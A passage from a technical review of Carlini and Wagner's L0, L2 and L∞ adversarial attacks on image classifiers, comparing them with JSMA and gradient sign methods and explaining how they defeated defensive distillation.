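| ImageNet | least likely | 97% | 1.03 | 29.1 |

Rounding may account for some of the failures on ImageNet, but the settings or the network could also be responsible. Surprisingly, the least likely class was the easier of the two to reach.

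### Distance against running time

DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack, is untargeted, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack on the easiest target class for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and with their untargeted attack for ImageNet. Their mean distances were 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. Their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, though none took more than a few minutes per image. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds for DeepFool and at least 10.4 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which had the harder task of reaching a specified class with high confidence.

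The search for $c$ takes much of the attack's running time, since every new value needs a full optimisation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2* (2018) criticises this search as computationally demanding and impractical for training on adversarial examples, and later attacks drop $c$ altogether. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) mentions fixing $c$ in advance as a simpler way to save time. The PyTorch library adversarial-attacks-pytorch also multiplies $f$ by one constant throughout its optimisation loop. A fixed value is risky when the right one is unknown. For example, with $c$ fixed at 0.1, the two-pixel attack would fail even though an adversarial example exists at a distance of 0.4.

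Other libraries keep the search but shorten it. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* defaults to five values of $c$ with 1,000 iterations each and may stop early, so it runs at most 5,000 iterations, compared with 90,000 in Carlini's code and 200,000 in the comparison of losses. The lower count is more reasonable than it looks, because Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations in 92% of Carlini and Wagner's runs. Those runs were on undefended networks, though, and a defence may well slow the optimiser. Two papers that report "the C&W attack" may therefore have used searches of very different strength, and the one with the shorter search will tend to make its model look more robust.

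## The L0 and L∞ attacks and the comparison with JSMA

The squared L2 distance suits gradient descent because its slope is nonzero for every changed pixel and grows with the change. L0 and L∞ lack these properties, so Carlini and Wagner could not simply put them into the objective of the L2 attack. Their L0 and L∞ attacks instead solve a series of easier problems, each starting from the previous solution.

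### Why gradient descent fails on these distances

If the optimiser reduces the change to a pixel from 0.3 to 0.2, the L0 distance stays the same. The distance drops only when the change reaches exactly zero, and the gradient does not point towards that drop. An optimiser that follows the gradient of $\|\delta\|_0 + c \cdot f$ therefore minimises only $f$.

The L∞ distance does have a gradient, but it is nonzero only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner give the example of two pixels with changes of 0.5 and slightly less than 0.5. The distance term reduces only the first change, so the $f$ term can increase the second without penalty. After one step the second may be slightly above 0.5 and the first slightly below, and the distance term then reduces only the second. The search can alternate like this with hardly any progress.

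The two-pixel problem from the previous section behaves the same way. Its image is (0.3, 0.3) and its loss is $f = \max(2 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2,\ 0)$. With $c = 0.2$, the gradient of $\|\delta\|_\infty + c \cdot f$ short of the boundary is

$$(0.4,\ -0.8) \ \text{ if } \delta_1 > \delta_2 > 0 \qquad\qquad (-0.6,\ 0.2) \ \text{ if } \delta_2 > \delta_1 > 0$$

Each step of gradient descent on the L∞ distance reduces the change to whichever pixel has the larger perturbation and increases the change to the other. With two pixels the search still makes slow progress, but an image has hundreds or thousands, and the distance term penalizes only one of them at a time.

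### The L0 attack

The L0 attack uses the L2 attack to identify pixels that don't need to change. It starts with every pixel allowed to change and runs the L2 attack. It then picks the pixel that contributed least to the misclassification, returns it to its original value and freezes it there. It repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails, then returns the last successful adversarial image.

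To measure a pixel's contribution, the attack multiplies how far the pixel moved by how strongly $f$ responds to it. In pseudocode, with the settings in the paper:

```
input: image x, target t

allowed = all pixels;  start = x;  c = 0.0001;  best = none

repeat:
    run the L2 attack from start, changing only allowed pixels
    while it fails and c is at most 10^10:
        c = 2 · c
        run it again
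    if it still fails:  return best
    best = the adversarial image it found
    δ = best − x
    g = gradient of f at best
    find the allowed pixel i with the smallest |g[i] · δ[i]|
    remove i from allowed
    start = best, with pixel i back at its value in x
```

Starting from the previous solution makes the attack faster. The best image with 101 frozen pixels is usually very similar to the best with 100, so the optimiser takes few steps to get from one to the other.

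In the two-pixel problem, the L2 attack first finds $\delta = (0.24, 0.32)$. The derivatives of $f$ just before the boundary are −3 and −4, so the contributions are 3 × 0.24 = 0.72 and 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 in absolute value. The attack freezes pixel 1, which contributes less. Closing the whole gap of 2 with pixel 2 alone takes a change of 0.5 and gives the image (0.3, 0.8). The attack then freezes pixel 2 as well, has nothing left to change, and returns (0.3, 0.8), with an L0 distance of 1. The L2 distance rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but an L0 attack only tries to minimize the number of changed pixels.

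The constant $c$ has to rise as fewer pixels are free to change. The smallest value that works is 0.16 with both pixels free and 0.25 with only pixel 2 free. The attack doubles $c$ from 0.0001, so it succeeds at 0.2048 in the first round and at 0.4096 in the second. The last round can't succeed, but the attack stops only after trying another 35 values of $c$, up to the limit of $10^{10}$.

A simpler rule would ignore the gradient and freeze the pixel that changed least. Carlini and Wagner tried this and ended up with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The difference is a little surprising, because at an exact L2 solution each pixel's change is proportional to its gradient, so both rules give the same order. The exceptions are pixels that have reached 0 or 1. A pixel that starts at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but if $f$ responds strongly to it, that small rise may still account for much of the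 change in $f$. The simpler rule would freeze that pixel early. This probably explains much of the difference, along with L2 solutions that haven't fully converged.

### Shrinking a set or growing one

JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no changed pixels and adding two per round. It chooses them based on the gradient at an image that the network still labels correctly, which does not reliably show which pixels will be useful once many others have changed too. The L0 attack makes each choice from a working adversarial example, so it can base the choice on each pixel's contribution to that example. Carlini and Wagner give this difference as the intuitive reason for their attack's advantage.

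Two other differences may matter as much. JSMA sets each chosen pixel to its extreme value and does not change it again, while the L0 attack readjusts all the remaining pixels in every round. JSMA also changes pixels in pairs. In the two-pixel problem, it could only raise both pixels to 1, for an L0 distance of 2, although changing one pixel is enough.

The L0 attack is still greedy, because it never unfreezes a pixel. Carlini and Wagner therefore describe the result as a minimal, but possibly not minimum, set of pixels. Removing any one more pixel makes the attack fail, but a smaller set of different pixels may exist.

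### The sign of the selection rule

The paper gives the rule for choosing which pixel to freeze as $i = \arg\min_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$, with $g = \nabla f(x+\delta)$. As printed, the rule picks the wrong pixel. The attack lowers $f$, so a useful pixel has a negative product. In the two-pixel problem the products are −0.72 and −1.28, so the rule freezes the pixel with −1.28, which is the more useful one. But Carlini and Wagner describe $g_i$ in the text as the reduction in $f$ per unit of change, which is the gradient with its sign reversed. With that sign, the rule freezes the less useful pixel, as they intended.

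The mistake is harmless in this example because changing pixel 1 alone by 0.67 also closes the gap. If pixel 1 had started at 0.4, it could rise by only 0.6, which would close 1.8 of the gap of 2. The literal rule would then freeze pixel 2, fail in the next round, and return an image with two changed pixels.

The released code avoids the problem. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, multiplies absolute changes by absolute gradients and freezes the smallest products first. The code differs from the paper in some other ways:

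- It can freeze several pixels per round. It stops when a frozen pixel's score exceeds 0.01, or when the number frozen reaches 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels. With 784 changed pixels, that is at most 9 in one round.
- It tries values of $c$ from 0.001 to 2,000,000, with up to 1,000 Adam steps for each, and moves on as soon as the target class wins.
- For colour images, it adds up the signed changes of the three channels before taking the absolute value. A pixel that gains as much red as it loses blue therefore scores zero, even if both changes are large.
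- It takes the gradient of the whole objective, after the target class has already won. The label term is normally flat there, so the score appears to depend on the distance term alone, which isn't the score that the paper describes.

The last two may make the attack weaker than it could be, although it isn't clear whether the published results came from exactly this version of the code.

The limits on freezing also make the attack slow on large inputs. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_l0*, notes that with the 0.01 limit the attack in practice freezes one audio sample at a time, which is not feasible for speech. Villalba's version freezes up to half of the changed values per round.

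### The L∞ attack

To stop the oscillation, the L∞ attack penalises every large change at once. It replaces the distance with a threshold $\tau$ and charges each pixel only for the part of its change above $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } \ c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\ 0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ starts at 1, where it has no effect. If the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and starts again from that example. Otherwise it stops. As in the L0 attack, $c$ starts very low and doubles after each failure until it reaches a limit.

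Carlini and Wagner print the penalty with $\delta_i$ instead of $|\delta_i|$. Without the absolute value, the penalty would not limit how much darker a pixel could get. This must be a misprint, and *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) gives the formula with the absolute value.

In the two-pixel problem, the smallest L∞ change moves both pixels equally. If each moves by $d$, the gap closes when $7d = 2$, so the minimum is 2/7, or about 0.286. The attack can only test thresholds of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. At $0.9^{11} \approx 0.314$, two changes within the threshold can close a gap of up to 2.20, so the attack succeeds. At $0.9^{12} \approx 0.282$, two such changes can close only 1.98. With a small $c$, the search stops there and the label doesn't change. With $c$ above 0.25, the search pushes pixel 2 over the threshold to about 0.288, so the round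 fails. The attack therefore returns an example whose largest change is between 0.286 and 0.314.

Each threshold is 0.9 times the previous one, so the result can be up to 11% above the true minimum even if every round is solved perfectly. A factor closer to 1 would narrow this gap but take more rounds.

Two later implementations, Villalba's (2020) *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.carlini_wagner_linf* and *attack_cw.py*, which its documentation describes as based on Carlini's reference code, save rounds by lowering $\tau$ to the largest change actually present before multiplying by 0.9. If the first round of the two-pixel problem ends at (0.24, 0.32), the next threshold is 0.288, which still works, and the one after that fails, so the search takes three rounds instead of thirteen. Both implementations stop once $\tau$ is down to 1/256, about one level of an ordinary image file.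 To choose $c$, Villalba's implementation doubles it, while *attack_cw.py* by default tries five values using the midpoint search from the L2 attack.

Unlike the original, the "C&W L∞ attack" in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* has no threshold schedule. The user sets a limit $\epsilon$, and a change of variables keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value, much as the tanh variable keeps pixels between 0 and 1. This difference is documented, but a paper that reports results only for "C&W L∞" may have used either version.

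### Easy and hard targets

Some targets are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report three figures for each attack:

- In the **average case**, the target is a random wrong class.
- In the **best case**, they attack every wrong class and keep the one that needed the smallest change.
- In the **worst case**, they do the same and keep the one that needed the largest.

"Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view. The best case is close to an untargeted attack, and the worst case shows how much distortion an attacker might need if they can't choose the target.

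Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For JSMA they used the implementation in the CleverHans library, after making it 50 times faster, and they wrote their own versions of DeepFool and the two gradient sign methods. For the gradient sign methods they searched for the smallest $\epsilon$ that produced the target class. An attack counted as successful if it produced the target class, whatever the distance. The table gives mean distances over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

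| Attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR-10 best | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0 (pixels)** | | | | | | |
| C&W L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| C&W L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
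| **L∞** | | | | | | |
| C&W L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

### How many pixels JSMA wasted

The L0 attack needed far fewer pixels than JSMA. For an average target on CIFAR-10, it changed 13 pixels, against 58 for JSMA-Z (which uses the logits) and 110 for JSMA-F (which uses the softmax probabilities). On MNIST, the figures were 16, 56 and 45. In every comparison, the L0 attack needed between about a sixth and a half as many pixels as the better JSMA version. Some of the CIFAR-10 gap may come from counting a colour pixel once however many of its channels change, since JSMA chooses channels separately.

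JSMA's success rates here, at 98% or more, are not comparable with the 97.10% that Papernot and colleagues reported, because the original attack could change at most 112 pixels. JSMA-Z changes an average of 180 pixels in the worst case on MNIST, so many of those attempts would have counted as failures under the original limit. Without a limit on the number of pixels changed, nearly every attempt succeeds, and only the distance indicates how good the search is.

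The pixel counts also depend on the network. In the earlier version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner used different models and reported that, for random targets, the L0 attack changed 22.3 pixels on MNIST and 4.15 on CIFAR-10. JSMA changed 21.1 pixels on CIFAR-10, so the L0 attack's advantage there was similar, and I would trust the ratio more than the counts.

A weak attack can give a wrong picture of how a network classifies images. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA to brighten pixels in a completely black image until the network classified it as a chosen digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result clearly looked like the digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their attacks, and none of the resulting digits were recognisable. The network therefore doesn't need a digit-like shape to predict a digit, although JSMA's results might suggest that it does. The shapes in those results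 came from pixels that JSMA changed unnecessarily.

Carlini and Wagner say that the L0 attack's changes are visually noticeable on MNIST, with a 7 turned into a 6 as perhaps the worst case. Xu and colleagues found that, for the same attack on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel in an image averaged 0.996, so at least one pixel in nearly every image went from one extreme to the other.

Xu and colleagues' results support the CIFAR-10 comparison but are less clear for MNIST. When the target was the next class in the list, the L0 attack changed 1.9% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and JSMA changed 7.9%, and both always succeeded. On MNIST both changed 4.7%, but the L0 attack succeeded on more digits and with higher confidence, which is harder. JSMA succeeded on only 71% of the digits, and its examples had an average confidence of 75%, against 99.99% for the L0 attack.

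### "Never worse"

The abstract of Carlini and Wagner's paper describes the new attacks as often much more effective than earlier ones and "never worse", but the table has one exception. For the best case on CIFAR-10, the iterated gradient sign method reached a mean L∞ distance of 0.0078, and the C&W L∞ attack needed 0.0092, about 18% more.

The threshold schedule alone can't account for this, because it adds at most 11% to the distance. Rounding might explain the rest. One intensity level in an image file is about 0.004, so half a level is a quarter of the total change at these distances. The gradient sign method moved pixels by 1/256 per step, and its mean distance of 0.0078 is almost exactly two steps.

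A single exception of 0.0014 hardly matters in practice. The new attacks' large advantage is in L0 and L2. For L∞, the iterated method also succeeded every time on both datasets, and for an average CIFAR-10 target it needed only 8% more distance than the new attack. The gap between the iterated method and the one-step method is much bigger, since the one-step method failed on about half of the average-case targets. Carlini and Wagner call their L∞ results comparable in quality to earlier work, but the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* omits this qualification when it says that all three attacks consistently outperformed the earlier ones.

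In the earlier version of the paper, the fast gradient sign method had a lower mean L∞ distance on MNIST than the new attack (0.12 versus 0.14), but it succeeded on only 62% of the images.

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly:

| Attack | Untargeted | Average target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W L0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
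| JSMA-Z and JSMA-F | – (0%) | – (0%) | – (0%) |
| C&W L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.91 | – | – |
| C&W L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Fast gradient sign (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterated gradient sign (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

The column headings don't quite match the text, which describes the best and worst cases as approximations from 100 randomly chosen target classes. The hardest of those 100 need not be the network's least likely class.

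An average of 410 pixels is a smaller share of the image (0.5%) than 16 pixels is on MNIST (2%), so Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing distances between datasets.

JSMA's zeros reflect how much computation its search over pairs of pixels takes, not how many pixels it would have needed to change. The earlier version of the paper has a more informative result, from an untargeted adaptation of JSMA that Carlini and Wagner ran on ImageNet. This adaptation, which apparently picks pixels one at a time and so takes less computation, succeeded on 95% of the images with a mean of 109 pixels. That is about 2.4 times the 45.5 pixels their own attack needed for the same goal, which is easier than a targeted attack, and the ratio is in line with the results on the smaller datasets.

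Carlini and Wagner also claim that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a value by one level, which fits the untargeted result. But the mean L∞ distortion is 0.006, or one and a half levels, for an average target and two and a half levels for the least likely target. The claim must therefore be false for many image-target pairs, although changes of two or three levels would also be very hard to see.

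### Running time

Carlini and Wagner reported that their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, and that their L∞ attack was about 10 times slower than the iterated gradient sign method. They gave no times in seconds because they had optimised some implementations more than others, and they thought an unfair comparison was worse than none. Their L2 attack processed hundreds of images at once on a graphics card, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they had not done this for the L0 and L∞ attacks. Their fast gradient sign code was also parallel, but their JSMA code was not.

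Xu and colleagues did publish times, in seconds per image on a single desktop graphics card. The C&W attacks and JSMA aimed for the next class:

| Dataset | C&W L0 | JSMA | C&W L∞ | Iterated gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 68.8 | 0.8 | 51.2 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 367 | 8.4 | 225 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | 608 | – | 211 | 0.2 |

These gaps are much wider than Carlini and Wagner estimated. The L0 attack took 86 times as long as JSMA on MNIST and 44 times as long on CIFAR-10. The L∞ attack took about 1,000 times as long as the iterated method or more, but the comparison is uneven because the iterated method was untargeted and used one fixed $\epsilon$ instead of searching for the smallest. Ten minutes for an ImageNet picture is also longer than the "few minutes" Carlini and Wagner gave as the maximum for any attack. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports similar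 times for the L0 attack, 300 seconds on MNIST and 283 on CIFAR-10.

The L0 attack's stopping rule adds to its running time. If the last successful round used a $c$ of about 1, the released code tries 21 more values of $c$ before stopping, which takes 21,000 Adam steps and doesn't improve the result.

A few minutes per adversarial example hardly matter to an attacker who needs only one, but they limit how many images someone can use to test a defence. Xu and colleagues used 100 per dataset because some of the attacks took so much computation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* also used 100 for the L∞ attack, which it ran on MNIST over a grid of 8 values of $c$ and 30 thresholds, with up to 2,000 steps for each combination, or as many as 480,000 steps per digit. With only 100 images, the true failure rate could still be about 3% even after a perfect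 score.

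## How the attacks defeated defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the defence that had all but stopped JSMA, adapts a technique for compressing a large network by training a smaller one to copy its output probabilities. In the defensive version both networks have the same size, and the defender also changes a number in the softmax function called the temperature, $T$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

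Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. Higher temperatures flatten the probabilities. At $T = 100$, the logits (2, 1, 0) give about (0.337, 0.333, 0.330) instead of (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
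3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from fitting its training data too tightly. If a badly written 7 looks like a 1, the teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, which contains more information than the label "7" alone. They expected the second network to learn a smoother function that was less sensitive to small changes in the input.

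To test this, they used JSMA to try to turn 100 images from each dataset into each of the nine other classes, with at most 112 changed values per image. The success rate fell steeply as the training temperature rose:

| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
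| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

The defence had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images. At $T = 20$, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

Soft labels alone seem to provide very little protection. At $T = 1$, JSMA's success rate barely fell on MNIST and rose on CIFAR-10, so the protection seems to come from the higher temperature.

The fast gradient sign method fared no better than JSMA. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method's success rate on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$ fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5% at $T = 100$.

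### Why the gradients vanished

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every derivative of the probabilities smaller. Papernot and colleagues proved this. They expected the network's weights to preserve the lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but wrote that this expectation needed further analysis.

Defensive distillation trains the network to match its labels after softmax has divided the logits by $T$, so the network learns logits about $T$ times larger to compensate. At test time, softmax no longer divides the logits by $T$, but they remain large. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$.

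Suppose distillation did nothing except multiply every logit by 100. The largest logit would still be the largest, so every image would keep its label. The boundaries between classes would be in the same places, and so would every adversarial example. The gradients of the probabilities, however, would almost disappear. The derivatives of softmax are

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_i} = F_i(1 - F_i) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial Z_j} = -F_i F_j \ \text{ for } j \neq i$$

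With logits of (200, 100, 0), the second class has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ and the third about $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and can't represent anything much smaller than $10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores the probabilities as 1, a tiny number and 0, and every derivative is zero or close to it.

Papernot and colleagues had measured this effect. At $T = 100$, the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took the tiny gradients as evidence of a smoother model. The probabilities are nearly constant around those images, but they can still change abruptly at a nearby boundary.

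Their robustness figures have a similar problem. The average share of MNIST input values that JSMA had to change rose from 1.55% to 13.79%, the reported 790% increase. But JSMA stopped at 112 of 784 values, or 14.29%, and nearly all of its attempts on the distilled network failed, so the higher figure probably reflects this limit more than the distance to an adversarial example.

### Two ways for JSMA to fail

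JSMA-F, the softmax version that Papernot and colleagues used here, fails because its derivatives round to zero, so the saliency map does not show which pixels to change.

The logit version, JSMA-Z, keeps its gradients but also fails, because its $\beta$ gives very unlikely classes the same weight as likely ones. Suppose the least likely class has a logit of −100, and brightening a pixel would raise it to −85 while raising the target's logit by 10. The change would help the attacker, because the least likely class would still have practically no chance of being predicted. But the increase of 15 can make $\beta$ positive, and JSMA-Z then excludes the pixel.

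According to Carlini and Wagner, distillation magnifies this fault by making the logits larger. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100, so their signs stay the same and JSMA-Z picks the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also differ in some other way. Perhaps training at a high temperature makes the logits of unlikely classes matter more to the training loss, so that they vary more from image to image.

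### A repaired JSMA

The first successful attack on the defence needed only small changes to JSMA. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper from July of that year, made three:

- They divided the logits by $T$ before applying softmax, which brought the gradients back to a normal size, and took the derivatives from the resulting probabilities $\hat F$.
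- They ranked pixels by $\alpha - \beta$ instead of $-\alpha\beta$.
- They changed one pixel at a time instead of two.

The attack then picks the pixel $p$ with the largest value of

$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat F(x)_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F(x)_j}{\partial x_p}$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero and the rule, like JSMA-F, favours the pixels that raise the target's probability fastest. Any single pixel that raises this probability meets both of JSMA's conditions, so the attack no longer needs pairs.

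Carlini and Wagner found that ranking pixels by $\alpha - \beta$ improved the results slightly. In exact arithmetic, the old rule would rank the pixels that raise the target's probability in the same order, because $\beta = -\alpha$. The gain may come from rounding, or from steps where no pixel raises that probability and the old rule would stop.

On MNIST networks distilled at $T = 100$, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The paper gives this as 4.7% of 768 pixels, but MNIST images have 784, so the share is about 4.6%. The attack also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

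The same attack on an ordinary network succeeded only 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Distillation therefore appeared to make the network easier to attack, though Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had modified the attack for distilled networks.

Papernot and colleagues had argued that their defence would not start an arms race, since it was unclear how an attacker could use knowledge of it. The repaired attack uses that knowledge directly, by undoing the change of temperature.

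### Did the attack need to be sophisticated?

Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, argue that simpler attacks were enough to defeat defensive distillation. They trained networks to distinguish two MNIST digits and distilled them at $T = 30$. The untargeted gradient sign methods and JSMA mostly failed, while the targeted gradient sign methods and the C&W attack succeeded.

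This seems odd, because with only two classes, leaving the correct class and reaching the other one are the same goal. The difference is in the quantity that each attack differentiates. On an image that the network classifies with near certainty, the correct class $s$ has a probability close to 1 and the target $t$ a probability close to 0:

| Quantity | Slope with respect to its own logit | Value on a confident image | Where it is used |
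|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log F_s$ | $-(1 - F_s)$ | about 0 | untargeted gradient sign |
| $F_t$ | $F_t(1 - F_t)$ | about 0 | JSMA-F |
| $-\log F_t$ | $-(1 - F_t)$ | about −1 | targeted gradient sign |
| $Z_t$ | 1 | 1 | C&W attacks |

The second and third rows differ because of the logarithm. Differentiating $\log F_t$ divides the tiny slope of $F_t$ by the equally tiny $F_t$, so the result is close to 1.

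Carlini and Wagner, by contrast, reported that all earlier attacks, including L-BFGS with a targeted loss, failed on distilled networks. How the software computes the loss may explain the disagreement. If it computes the probability first, $F_t$ rounds to zero and can't be used as a divisor. If it computes $\log F_t$ directly from the logits, the slope stays nonzero. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again with their logit loss, and they proposed dividing the logits by $T$ as another fix.

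Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation still stopped the fast gradient sign method after they divided the logits by $T$, and that they did not know why. Katzir and Elovici succeeded with the targeted version, but on a task with two classes, which is easier than reaching one chosen digit out of nine. Even on undefended ten-class MNIST networks, this one-step attack had reached only 42% of randomly chosen targets.

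Katzir and Elovici's account of JSMA is also incomplete. They attribute the attack's failure to the vanishing derivative of the correct class's probability, but the target probability's derivative vanishes too, as the second row shows. Their claim that distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks is misleading, because only the gradient of the usual untargeted loss disappears, and a successful targeted attack also makes the network give a wrong label.

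Another experiment by Carlini and Wagner supports the logit explanation. They trained a single network without a teacher, using ordinary labels and a high temperature, and then set the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network was as accurate and resistant as a distilled one, so the second round of training seems to have been unnecessary.

### The three attacks on distilled networks

The C&W attacks compute their loss from the logits, so they need no modification for distilled networks. Larger logits only change which value of $c$ is suitable. If every logit in the earlier two-pixel example were 100 times larger, the loss would be $\max(200 - 300\delta_1 - 400\delta_2,\ 0)$. The best change would still be (0.24, 0.32), and the smallest $c$ that works would fall from 0.16 to 0.0016. The search for $c$ would find a working value on its second attempt.

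Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at $T = 100$ with the original design. All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distance on an undefended network, followed by the mean distance on a distilled one:

| Attack and dataset | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 8.5 → 10 | 16 → 19 | 33 → 36 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 → 7.4 | 13 → 15 | 24 → 29 |
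| L2, MNIST | 1.36 → 1.7 | 1.76 → 2.2 | 2.60 → 2.9 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| L∞, MNIST | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 → 0.002 | 0.013 → 0.023 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The 0.002 must be a misprint. Rounded pixels change in steps of about 0.004, so the mean could be that low only if about half of the images needed no change.

The L0 results are the closest match to the original robustness claims, which were also based on the easiest of the nine targets for each image. Papernot and colleagues had reported that defensive distillation increased robustness by 790% on MNIST and 556% on CIFAR-10. With the C&W L0 attack, the increases were about 18% and 25%.

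Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but it understates the effect on CIFAR-10, where the attacker had to change the images more. The average L2 distance rose by about 80%, to 0.60, and the worst-case L∞ distance doubled. An L2 distance of 0.60 is still small, since it changes each value by under three intensity levels if spread evenly.

The cause of this increase is unclear. The undefended CIFAR-10 network severely overfitted its training data, with 98% accuracy on training images and 80% on test images, and soft labels may have reduced this. The increase could also be ordinary variation between two trained networks.

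On MNIST, distillation temperature had no visible effect on the L2 attack. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked each with JSMA and with their L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original defensive distillation paper. For the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance to the adversarial examples was −0.05. They did not repeat the experiment on CIFAR-10, where a temperature effect would have been more interesting.

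Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) independently confirmed the main result in *EAD*. Both the C&W L2 attack and their own variant, which adds an L1 penalty, broke distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across a range of temperatures.

### Attacking through an undefended model

Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without computing gradients on the distilled network. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network and tested them on the distilled one, relying on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to work on another. A defence that only hides the network's gradients does not protect against this attack, because the attacker never uses them.

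Examples that barely cross the first model's boundary may fail on the second, so the attacker raises the confidence $\kappa$. The test is to generate examples at several values of $\kappa$ and count how many also fool the second model.

Carlini and Wagner first tried this on two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the training data. The share of examples that transferred rose roughly linearly with $\kappa$ and levelled off near 100% at about $\kappa = 20$. When they replaced the second network with one distilled at $T = 100$, transfer reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$.

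Distillation made transfer somewhat harder but did not prevent it. A higher $\kappa$ also means a larger change to the image, and the transfer rate alone doesn't measure how much larger. Testing transfer is more useful for detecting a defence that only removes useful gradients than for measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Chen and colleagues repeated the transfer test and found less complete transfer. The C&W attack's success rate peaked at nearly 88%, also at $\kappa = 40$, while their own attack reached nearly 99% at $\kappa = 50$. The iterated gradient method, which has no confidence setting, stayed below 2%. They used 1,000 optimisation steps for each value of $c$ and counted only examples that kept their target label, and either choice could explain the lower C&W figure. They also found that setting $\kappa$ too high reduced transfer, because the optimiser sometimes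 failed to reach the required lead on the first model.

### The revised defence

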